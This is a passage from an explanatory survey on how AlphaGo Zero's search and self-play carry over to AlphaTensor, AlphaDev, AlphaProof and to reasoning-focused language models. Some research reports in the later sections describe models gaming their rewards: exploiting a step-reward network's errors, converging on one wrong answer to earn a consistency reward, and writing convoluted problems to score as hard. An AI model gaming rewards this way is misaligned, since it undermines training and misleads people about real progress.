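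So far, the reply holds for attacks that engineers have already seen, but not for attacks in general. Part of the criticism also stands, because the training games that help come from opponents and positions that self-play did not supply. In Go, such a failure means only a lost game, and researchers can generate as many attacks as their resources allow. When people are trying to defeat a program, a high rating from self-play is weak evidence that it will withstand their attacks.

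## Mathematics and algorithm design as single-player games

No adversary can invalidate a correct proof in the way that one can make a superhuman Go program lose. In mathematics and algorithm design, a computer can often check exactly whether a proposed answer is correct, even if nobody knew the answer beforehand. If a program's network misjudges unusual positions, as KataGo's does, the program may fail to find an answer, but the check will still reject wrong ones.

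Most of AlphaGo Zero's method works without an opponent. The task still needs a state, a set of legal moves and a score, but the network, the search and the training loop can stay much the same. The search becomes simpler because it no longer switches between two sides.

Self-play supplies an evenly matched opponent and varied positions. A single-player game with one starting point and a distant goal provides neither. A beginner may never reach the goal, and a program that has reached it once may repeat the same solution. Engineers therefore have to supply the curriculum another way, and DeepMind's three best-known systems of this kind each do this differently.

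### Matrix multiplication as a game

Multiplying two 2 by 2 matrices (square tables of numbers) in the usual way takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven but requires more additions. The entries can themselves be blocks of a larger matrix, so a program can apply the method repeatedly and the savings compound. Applied twice, the method multiplies two 4 by 4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64.

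Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned this search into a game for AlphaTensor, a program built on AlphaZero. The state of the game is a tensor, here a three-dimensional block of numbers. For 2 by 2 matrices A and B with product C, the block is 4 by 4 by 4 because each matrix has four entries. It starts with a 1 in the eight positions where an entry of A times an entry of B is a term in an entry of C, and a 0 everywhere else.

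To make a move, the player writes down three lists of coefficients. The list u selects entries of A to add together, v does the same for B, and w selects the entries of C that will use the product of the two sums. Each move therefore represents one multiplication, and it subtracts what that multiplication accounts for:

S ← S − u ⊗ v ⊗ w,

where ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of the others. If only zeros remain, the moves form a correct multiplication method, and the number of moves is the number of multiplications.

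Strassen's method shows why the game is hard. One of its multiplications is (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂), which contributes to c₁₁ and c₂₂. As an opening move, it subtracts 1 from eight entries of the tensor. Two of these were 1 and become 0, but the other six were 0 and become −1, so the number of non-zero entries rises from 8 to 12. A player who tried to remove as many non-zero entries as possible on each move would avoid this one, yet only six more moves are needed to clear the tensor, for a total of seven. The obvious method, which removes a single 1 on each move, takes eight.

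Each move subtracts one point from the score. If the player runs out of moves, it loses further points based on an upper bound on how many more moves the remaining tensor would need. Unlike lost games of Go, failed games therefore get different scores.

### What DeepMind kept and what it added

AlphaTensor keeps AlphaZero's policy and value network, its tree search with a PUCT formula, and its use of visit counts to train the policy. But it samples moves from its policy because there are too many to list. In arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0, a move for 4 by 4 matrices consists of 48 binary choices, so there are about 280 trillion possible moves. The search also uses an optimistic estimate of the value instead of the average, because the aim is to find one excellent solution rather than to play well every time.

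Google DeepMind (2022) acknowledged that the task "significantly departs from traditional games". The team designed a new transformer network around the fact that reordering a tensor's slices doesn't change the number of moves needed. They also made two additions to replace the curriculum that an opponent would provide.

AlphaTensor trained partly on artificial examples. Breaking a tensor into simple pieces is hard, but adding pieces together is easy, so DeepMind generated 5 million tensors from random pieces and trained the network to recover those pieces. Combining these examples with AlphaTensor's own games worked much better than using either alone, although the random tensors had different properties from the real targets.

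The other addition is a random change of basis at the start of a game. This represents the same matrix multiplication as a different tensor, and a solution for that tensor converts back into a solution for the original. The team typically used 100,000 changes of basis. They also trained one network on all matrix shapes up to 5 by 5, which improved its results.

AlphaTensor's training included no human multiplication methods, but these additions rely on considerable mathematical knowledge about tensors. Training took a week, with 64 TPU cores updating the network and 1,600 copies of the program generating games. *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023) criticises the complex architecture and the lack of an estimate of how long the trained program must run to find a new method. In *OpenTensor* (2024), Sun and Li reproduced the approach outside DeepMind and reported that changes to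 the artificial examples made it learn faster.

### The 4 by 4 result and what followed

AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 by 4 matrices modulo 2 with 47 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in over fifty years. Applied recursively, this method multiplies N by N matrices in about N^2.78 steps instead of N^2.81. It doesn't work for ordinary numbers, where AlphaTensor only matched 49, though in more than 14,000 different ways. For multiplying a 4 by 5 matrix by a 5 by 5 one in ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications from 80 to 76.

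| Matrices | Best before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor | Best by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4, modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | 47 |
| 4 by 4, ordinary arithmetic | 49 | 49 | 48 |
| 5 by 5, modulo 2 | 98 | 96 | 93 |

Later improvements came from other methods. Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*, start from a known method and change it at random without ever making it incorrect. If two pieces share a factor A, they can use the identity

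A⊗B⊗C + A⊗B′⊗C′ = A⊗(B + B′)⊗C + A⊗B′⊗(C′ − C).

This "flip" leaves the number of pieces the same, but many flips sometimes leave the pieces arranged so that one can be eliminated. Within about two months of AlphaTensor's publication, a random walk of such flips had matched its 47 and reduced its 96 to 95, without a neural network.

*GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F2* (Medley, Gokul and colleagues, 2026) describes a much faster program for such walks. Starting from the ordinary method, which uses 64 multiplications, the program reached 47 in an average of 40 seconds on one graphics processor. It ran on newer hardware with settings tuned for each matrix size, so that time can't be compared fairly with AlphaTensor's week of training. Even so, the problem clearly doesn't require a learned policy and value. AlphaTensor still deserves credit for reaching 47 first, since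 Kauers and Moosbauer were responding to its result.

The improvement for ordinary numbers took two steps, according to *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026). First, AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system, found a method that uses 48 multiplications but needs complex numbers. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) then removed that requirement.

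An exact check of a method doesn't show that it is the best possible. Clearing the tensor in 47 moves proves that 47 multiplications are enough, but it doesn't rule out a method with 46. For 3 by 3 matrices modulo 2, *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (October 2026) proved that 22 multiplications can't suffice, so the method AlphaTensor had found, with 23, uses the fewest possible.

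Fewer multiplications don't guarantee a faster program either, because additions and moving data also take time. When the team added measured running time to the reward, AlphaTensor found methods that still used 49 multiplications but ran faster than Strassen's on a particular chip. Methods tuned for one chip did poorly on another.

### Sorting as a game

AlphaDev writes short programs in assembly language, the elementary instructions of a processor. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) calls this task AssemblyGame. The state is the program so far and the contents of the processor's memory after running it on test inputs. A move adds one instruction. The reward depends on whether the outputs are correct and on the program's length or running time. AlphaDev has no curriculum of varied problems, but it gets feedback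 on the outputs of unfinished programs.

AlphaDev found routines for sorting three and five numbers with 17 and 42 instructions, while the best existing ones had 18 and 46. For four numbers it matched the existing 28. A brute-force search confirmed that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three numbers. In one case, the old routine computed the smallest of A, B and C after an earlier step had ensured that B was no larger than C. AlphaDev's version computes only the smaller of A and B, which gives the same result with one instruction fewer.

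Google DeepMind (2023) announced that AlphaDev's algorithms surpassed "those honed by scientists and engineers over decades". This is accurate, but the size of the improvement varied widely. In a standard C++ library, AlphaDev's routines made sorting five elements up to 70% faster and sorting more than 250,000 elements about 1.7% faster. The 70% figure overstates what the search discovered, because some of the gain came from writing the routines without branches (if–else jumps), which the best human routines already did. For routines that handle lists of varying length, AlphaDev's programs took 4% to 6% less time than the human benchmarks.

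The team also replaced AlphaDev's learning with a random search that edits programs. Starting from nothing, the random search failed to match AlphaDev. Starting from a near-optimal program, it matched AlphaDev on the fixed-length routines with less computation, but it produced slower programs for routines that needed branches. The learned search therefore has an advantage on the harder problems, and a smaller one, if any, where a good human solution already exists.

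AlphaDev's tree search and its policy and value network came from AlphaZero. The team added separate network components for the program and the processor's memory, separate value estimates for correctness and speed, and rules to exclude illegal or redundant instructions. They also trained AlphaDev to write a routine for decoding numbers in a compact data format, which ran about three times as fast as the human version on single values. The reward for that task was based on 80 test inputs chosen to cover common cases, and passing those tests is weaker evidence of correctness than passing an exact check.

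### Proofs as a game

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. Users build proofs with tactics, short commands that change what remains to be proved. In a proof that there are infinitely many primes, for example, one tactic might introduce p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents AlphaProof, which treats proving a theorem in Lean as a game. The state contains the known hypotheses and the remaining goals, and a move is one tactic, written as text. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, which rewards short proofs. Lean serves as a perfect simulator during the search and as an exact check on the finished proof.

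Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaProof starts from human data. Its network, a transformer with 3 billion parameters, first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then trained on 300,000 proof steps that people had written for Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. In Go, random moves are legal and every game produces a result. Random text is almost never a valid Lean tactic, so a network that began with random weights would have had very little to learn from.

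The next difficulty was finding enough problems, because mathematics has no single starting statement that leads to all the rest, as the empty board leads to every game of Go. The team used a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements, making several attempts at each problem. In a test on 50 olympiad problems, the translator was right only 60% of the time. Mistakes did little harm, though, because a wrong translation is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days of computation, more than the 80,000 used for reinforcement learning.

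A component called the matchmaker chooses which problems AlphaProof attempts and allows longer searches after failures. It favours new problems and those AlphaProof solves only some of the time over those AlphaProof always or never solves. This helps keep the difficulty close to AlphaProof's current ability, much as an evenly matched opponent does in self-play.

### How AlphaProof searches and learns

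AlphaProof's search follows a PUCT formula, with tactics sampled from the network because nobody could list them all. It samples more tactics at states that it visits often. If V is minus the estimated number of tactics still needed, the search scores a move as

Q = γ^(−V−1),

where γ is a number below 1. With an invented γ of 0.9, a goal one tactic from completion scores 1, and a goal ten tactics away scores 0.9⁹, or about 0.39.

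Proofs also differ from Go in that a tactic can split a goal into several parts, all of which need a proof. The search then replaces Q with 1 − Q so that it favours the hardest part, because proving the easier parts is useless if the hardest cannot be proved. If one part needs three tactics and the other ten, their scores are 0.19 and 0.61, and the search tends to work on the longer one.

AlphaProof also never commits to a move. In Go, a player can't take a move back, so AlphaGo Zero plays one and then searches again. AlphaProof keeps a single search tree for the whole problem and can return to any earlier state until it finds a proof or reaches its search limit.

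The training also differs, because AlphaProof's policy learns from the tactics in completed proofs and disproofs instead of from visit counts, and the system discards failed attempts. The loop is still broadly the same, since the search finds proofs that the network would miss by itself and the network learns to suggest their steps. By the end of training, AlphaProof solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 simulations per problem, which earlier versions could not do even with far more search.

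For each of the hardest problems, Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of formal variants, including simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. AlphaProof then runs its usual training loop again on these variants and the original problem. The team tested this on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), excluding geometry, and from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

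| Average computation per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days of training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days of training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The improvement is large, but the last row uses 1,000 times as much computation as 12 hours of search, and the table doesn't show what search alone would achieve with that much. With the most computation, AlphaProof solved over 70% of the IMO problems in algebra and number theory but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

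### The 2024 olympiad

Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July 2024 that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of that year's six IMO problems. AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest, which only five human contestants had solved, but it did not solve either combinatorics problem. The two systems together scored 28 out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. This was the first medal-level result by an AI system, though AI has gone much further in mathematics since. Each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days of training on variants of the problem, far longer than contestants have.

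AlphaProof also had help from experts, who translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand, because Lean can check a proof of a formal statement but can't check whether that statement matches the original problem. Some problems asked for an answer, such as all the functions with a certain property, as well as a proof. Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each of these problems. In short searches, AlphaProof disproved 99% and 98% of the wrong candidates for two of the problems it went on to solve, but only 7% for the hardest.

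### How general the three systems are

| Claim | AlphaTensor | AlphaDev | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|---|
| General network | One network for many matrix shapes | Separate training for each routine | One network for many kinds of mathematics, with retraining for the hardest problems |
| General program | Within operations that a tensor can describe | Within short assembly programs | Within statements that Lean can express |
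| General algorithm | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a changed training target |
| General idea | Supported, though simpler search now does better | Supported mainly on harder routines | Supported |

AlphaProof comes closest to having a general network, because the same weights can attempt any problem that someone can state with Lean's library. But that breadth comes partly from the library, which people wrote, and from a large amount of human text. AlphaProof's creators point out that competition problems use a fixed set of concepts, while research often requires new ones.

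None of the three systems is evidence that AlphaZero itself is a general program. Fawzi and colleagues report that their additions substantially improved on a plain AlphaZero agent, and the other two systems also needed new networks and rewards. Each system is somewhat flexible within its own field. For example, AlphaTensor found an efficient way to multiply a vector by a skew-symmetric matrix (one whose entries change sign when reflected across the diagonal). *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) presents this as validation of AlphaTensor's generality. AlphaTensor solved only small cases, and the researchers spotted the pattern and proved it holds for every size.

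The evidence for a general algorithm is much stronger. Engineers redesigned the inputs, moves and rewards for three different tasks, kept most of the search and training loop, and obtained results that were new at the time. Random flips also succeeded, which shows that a problem suited to this algorithm can sometimes be solved without it.

### Which other "Alpha" systems belong to the family

Dean groups AlphaChip, which arranges the components of computer chips, with AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaProof as specialised versions of AlphaGo's approach. AlphaChip treats its task as a game, placing one block at a time and receiving a score for the finished layout. But the method that Google's researchers published in 2021 trains its policy by ordinary reinforcement learning and has no tree search, which is half of AlphaGo Zero's loop. Its results are therefore weak evidence about the value of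 the whole loop.

Dean also notes that AlphaFold, AlphaCode and AlphaEvolve do not seem to descend from AlphaGo, despite their names. DeepMind had hoped that AlphaGo Zero's techniques might tackle protein folding. AlphaFold did tackle it, but by learning from structures that scientists had determined by experiment. AlphaEvolve uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps the versions that score best. Like AlphaTensor, it depends on results that a computer can check, so its 48-multiplication method is evidence for the value of such checks but not for AlphaGo Zero's way of searching.

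## Whether the recipe carries over to language models

AlphaProof's moves are pieces of text, but after each one Lean computes exactly what is left to prove. Most tasks for language models have no such checker. A model that works through a problem in English may write thousands of tokens, and often a computer can check at most the final answer. Tree search, learning from results and self-play don't work equally well under these conditions, and researchers have mostly tried them separately.

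### Tree search over text

PUCT suits Go because a position has at most 362 legal moves, so the simulations can return to a promising one hundreds of times. Text has no comparable list of moves. If each move adds a sentence of 20 tokens, and only five tokens are plausible at each point, there are already about 95 trillion possible sentences. A model that writes a new sentence on each visit will therefore hardly ever write the same one twice, so nearly every branch will have a visit count of one and a value based on a single evaluation.

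Engineers can draw a few candidate sentences and search only among those, but then the search can't find anything better than the best of them. They can also make each token a move, so that the possible moves can be listed, but the tree then becomes thousands of moves deep, and most single tokens don't affect whether the answer is right. Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that PUCT may also be too greedy for reasoning, because it could favour obvious thoughts that are correct but don't solve the problem.

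Partial reasoning is also harder to evaluate than an unfinished game of Go. It may contain a mistake that the model later corrects, or it may be correct so far but never lead to an answer.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it ran into both problems. It had a language model mark off its reasoning steps and used a tree search, guided by an already trained value network, to find answers to a set of questions. It then trained the model and the value network on the results and repeated the process. DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand each point to keep the tree manageable, and the search tended to get stuck on mediocre lines of reasoning. The value network was hard to train well enough to guide each step, so the cycle didn't produce the steady improvement seen in Go. Search did help a finished model answer questions. DeepSeek gives no scores for the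 attempt and cautions that the failure doesn't show the approach can't work.

Later that year, *DeepSearch* (2025) reported success with tree search during reinforcement learning. Its model averaged 62.95% on tests of mathematical reasoning, a record for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the paper reports a 5.7-fold reduction in GPU hours.

### Counting ideas instead of wordings

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* that the trouble lies partly in the visit counts. In one example, the search has explored an algebraic substitution eight times. It then considers two new branches, one that repeats the substitution in different words and one that uses another method. Each new branch has one visit, so the search gives both the same bonus, although only one contains a new idea. The team proves, for a simplified model of search, that if every poor approach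 has m equivalent versions, counting visits to each version separately eventually wastes m times as much effort on poor approaches as counting them together.

The proposed remedy is to estimate how familiar an idea is. Each time the search produces text, the program pairs the model's internal representation of that text with a new random list of +1s and −1s, and a small extra network learns to predict the list from the representation. For a representation that has come up n times, the best prediction is the average of its n random lists. As n grows, the positive and negative numbers increasingly cancel. The mean square of the average is about 1/n, so the program can estimate n from it. The network makes similar predictions for similar representations, so exploring one wording of an idea also raises the estimated count for other wordings.

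The team trained two small language models with and without tree search, then tested them on five mathematics competitions.

| Training | How the model answers | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tree | One attempt | 21.6% | 52.0% |
| Ordinary tree search | One attempt | 22.3% | 53.3% |
| Search with learned counts | One attempt | 24.3% | 54.0% |
| No tree | Ordinary tree search | 27.5% | 59.7% |
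| Ordinary tree search | Ordinary tree search | 27.8% | 62.1% |
| Search with learned counts | Search with learned counts | 32.8% | 66.5% |

The learned counts clearly improve the search. The rows with one attempt are the better test of AlphaGo Zero's loop, because they measure how much the network itself gained from training with search. In those rows, ordinary tree search added about one point, and learned counts added two to three. Most of the benefit came from searching while answering. Some of that benefit comes from extra computation, since each search produces several complete answers and favours the most common one. In MuZero, by contrast, search was most useful during training.

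### One result for thousands of tokens

DeepSeek had much more success without a tree. To train a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it used questions in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer can check. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program gave each answer a reward r for being correct. (There was also a reward for using the right format, which the example below ignores.) DeepSeek then computed each answer's advantage by comparing it with the other 15:

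A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards.

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes every token more likely if its answer was right and less likely if it was wrong, by an amount that depends on its answer's advantage.

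This is a very crude way to assign credit. If a right answer begins with a false start of 3,000 tokens, training reinforces the false start as much as the step that solved the problem. The method works because such errors tend to cancel, though only over many answers. If all 16 answers contain the same false start, its total credit from the 4 right answers and 12 wrong ones is 4 × 1.73 − 12 × 0.58, or roughly zero. A step that appears mainly in right answers has a positive total. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

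On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang gives a similar example from Go. Two equally strong programs play 100 games of 300 moves, and one wins 51 to 49 because it happens to find a single better move. A method that imitates the winner has one useful example among about 30,000 moves. AlphaGo Zero's search would produce a separate training target for each move. Jang adds that learning from wins can still work with millions of games, especially if the method subtracts the expected result from the actual one, as DeepSeek's does.

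R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or 5.3 million answers in total. That is close to the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, although a single answer could run to tens of thousands of tokens. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

A tree can make the credit more precise. Zhang and colleagues score each step by the average result of the answers that continue from it, minus the average for all answers to the question. If a quarter of all answers are right, but three quarters of those that continue from a certain step are right, that step gets a credit of 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5.

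DeepSeek also tried training a separate network to reward individual steps. It found that general reasoning has no clear unit that counts as a step, and that it is hard to judge whether a step is correct. The language model also learned to exploit the network's mistakes. AlphaGo Zero's value network makes mistakes too, but training keeps comparing its predictions with game results, which the rules determine.

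During training, R1-Zero's answers grew longer and increasingly included checks, corrections and alternative approaches. This resembles a search in that the model can abandon one line of reasoning and try another. But it does so within one continuous text, without visit counts or a better training target for each step. Jang accepts that language models can reason in a human-like way without an explicit tree.

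### Language models that play games

Self-play transfers most directly when the language model plays a game. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play both sides of three zero-sum games: noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker, and a negotiation game. The model writes out its reasoning before each move, and training reinforces the text that led to wins.

The aim was to improve reasoning outside the games. The base model Qwen3-4B's average score on eight tests, mostly in mathematics and science, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training it to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the score only to 39.7%, while training on the simple poker game alone raised it to 43.4%. Liu and colleagues found examples of habits that might explain the transfer, such as working through cases separately and calculating expected values.

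These gains depend on the starting model. A version of Llama that its developers had already trained to follow instructions improved by only 2 points. Self-play may therefore partly bring out abilities that other training would also bring out.

The training also needed a correction that AlphaGo Zero's didn't. The first player in noughts and crosses has an advantage, so a win by that player is weaker evidence of skill. Liu and colleagues keep a running average of the results for each role in each game and reward the model for doing better than that average. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after about 200 training steps.

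### Language models that set their own problems

Other systems apply self-play to tasks that have no opponent. One role provides a curriculum by proposing problems, and another solves them.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model as both proposer and solver. As proposer, it writes a short program and an input, and Python computes the output. The solver gets two of these three parts and has to work out the third, for example by predicting the output or finding an input that produces a given output. Python checks the answer. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver never succeeds. A problem solved in two of eight attempts therefore earns 0.75, and one solved every time earns nothing.

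A 7-billion-parameter coding model improved from 40.2% to 50.4% on a combined average of programming and mathematics tests, 1.8 points better than the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although it had trained only on programming puzzles.

Much of this improvement may come from learning to solve problems rather than from the two roles improving together. With a general 7-billion-parameter model, the full method raised the average from 39.8% to 46.8%. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and not the proposer, the average still reached 45.4%. Larger models gained more, with an improvement of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion. The smallest model's progress on the kinds of puzzles it trained on levelled off after about 200 steps.

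R-Zero, another system from 2025, has a Challenger that learns to pose problems at the limit of a Solver's ability. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), the Challenger and Solver start from the same language model and use no human-written tasks. R-Zero generates its own answers, so it lacks the independent check that Absolute Zero gets from Python. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a few human-written examples to R-Zero's loop to guide the Challenger, and selects problems of medium difficulty.

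Some practical fields have an exact check. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) trains a model on optimisation problems that it sets itself, with rewards based on conventional optimisation software. The model averaged 81.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 69.1% when the solving role received no training. Adding a small amount of human-provided data raised the average only to 82.9%.

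### Where self-play stalls

Games of Go are always valid training data, but a language model can propose a problem that makes no sense. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng et al., 2026) tested how much this matters, using programming puzzles like those in Absolute Zero. A filter accepted a puzzle only if its program ran successfully and gave the same output twice. The model's accuracy rose from about 14% to 71% with the filter but fell to 0.2% without it, even though the reward still depended on running the program. Without the filter, the model had filled its training data with programs whose output was ambiguous, for example because it varied between runs.

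The team also tried rewarding the solver for agreeing with its other answers instead of for being correct. Accuracy still reached 67% with the filter, but without it the model learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned the maximum reward. Letting through just 5% of the faulty puzzles widened the gap between reward and true accuracy from 0.16 to 0.44, although accuracy on separate tests held up until the share was much larger.

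Even valid problems can stop being useful. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), Bailey, Wen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove about 3,300 mathematical statements in Lean. A second copy of the model wrote easier problems related to the unsolved ones. When its reward depended only on how difficult they were to solve, it learned to write long, convoluted statements, over 80% of which joined several alternative conclusions with "or". These were hard enough to earn the reward but did little to help with the original problems.

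A proposer can make a problem harder without making it worth solving. This difficulty doesn't arise in the same way in Go, where an opponent can make the game harder only by playing well. Bailey and colleagues therefore added a third copy of the model, the Guide, which rates each new problem for relevance and clarity. This kept the problems simple and let the system make progress on statements that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved. The team fitted a curve to each run and estimated that the system would eventually solve 67.1% of the statements, or 65.5% without the Guide. The difference is small, and people had refined the Guide's instructions by reading generated problems and looking for flaws.

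After 200 rounds, the small model had solved more of the statements than a model with 671 billion parameters did in four attempts at each. But the small model had made millions of attempts and trained on these same statements, so the result shows what repeated attempts and training can achieve on a fixed set of problems, not that the small model was better at mathematics in general. The team also tested a fixed problem-writer, as AlphaProof does when it trains on variants of a hard problem. This helped, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the writer could produce.

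Results elsewhere are mixed. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains models to answer questions with a search engine, found large early gains but little or no improvement from further rounds. In *MM-Zero* (2026), a model that interprets images improved from 50.7% to 54.1% on visual mathematics in three rounds, and its average accuracy was still rising after five. Five rounds are too few to show whether progress can continue as it did in AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run.

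### What human text supplies

The systems that play games or set their own problems all start from language models trained on human text, so none of them learns from scratch. "Zero data" in their descriptions means that people supplied no problems or answers for the later training.

DeepSeek's method, like AlphaProof, depends on a model trained on text because random text almost never succeeds. A language model with random weights that chooses among 100,000 tokens has one chance in 10^15 of writing a particular three-token answer. All 16 attempts would fail, every advantage would be zero, and training could not begin. DeepSeek's base model had already learned enough from text to get 15.6% of AIME answers right, an average of about 2.5 in every 16 attempts.

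The recipe may need a strong base model. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on the AIME, but models with 32 billion or more improved substantially. Size can't fully explain this, because Zhao and colleagues later got clear gains from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They also found that a model with extra training on code started out worse at mathematics than the general version but ended up slightly better.

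*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) did start from random weights. One network writes programs in a very simple language, and another learns to predict their output one byte at a time. Every program in this language runs, so even random ones produce data. Rewarding the first network for writing programs that are hard to predict would fail here too, because adding random bytes is enough to make a program hard to predict. Instead, the first network gets a higher reward when its output keeps the second network learning in the same direction as it has recently.

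The programs soon produced recognisable mathematics. The Fibonacci sequence appeared by round 512, whereas random sampling would have taken more than 53,000 rounds to find it. The second network also got steadily better at predicting English text, images and music, none of which it had trained on, although the team used some natural data to choose the training settings.

This is the closest parallel to AlphaGo Zero's blank start, but the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters and were far from useful language models. Cowsik and colleagues don't present the method as a replacement for human data. Self-play can teach general patterns such as repetition and nesting, but not facts about a particular world.

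### The bet on experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, thinks AI should learn much more from experience. In a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, he and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that imitating people is unlikely to take AI far beyond human ability in many fields. They expect agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that a system that surpasses people may eventually have little left to learn from problems people write.

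Silver left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence by reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever in Europe. The investment isn't evidence that Silver's approach will work. Three of the new cofounders had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which started by imitating human games.

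The opposing view is that human data made reinforcement learning practical for language by giving models enough ability to earn their first rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* supports a moderate version of this view. DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning finds ways of reasoning that human examples would not have taught, but that training on examples remains essential where nobody can define a reliable reward, as in creative writing. It used both to train the finished R1 model.

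The two sides disagree more about what will drive future progress than about today's systems. Human text is a very effective starting point, and R1-Zero's rise on the AIME shows that learning from results can improve a model a great deal from there. Neither fact establishes how far a system could get if most of its training came from experience.

The proofs of long-open mathematical problems that AI systems found in 2026 aren't by themselves evidence for Silver's side, because a correct proof doesn't show whether the system learned mainly from human text or from its own attempts, or whether it used tree search. AlphaProof counts as evidence for AlphaGo Zero's loop because its developers described how they trained it. Other systems' results can count for or against the loop only if their training is described in the same way.

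Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that "the jury is still out" on whether tree search can work for language models. He doubts that PUCT is the right rule for text, but thinks the broader idea of looking ahead to see which options are valuable could return in another form. He considers mathematics a better candidate than a business negotiation, because a mathematician can often back up and see which paths look promising. The experiments with learned counts fit this view. They improved on ordinary tree search by 4 to 5 points in mathematics, but by only about 2 points in answering questions with a search engine, where the model had fewer distinct approaches to explore.
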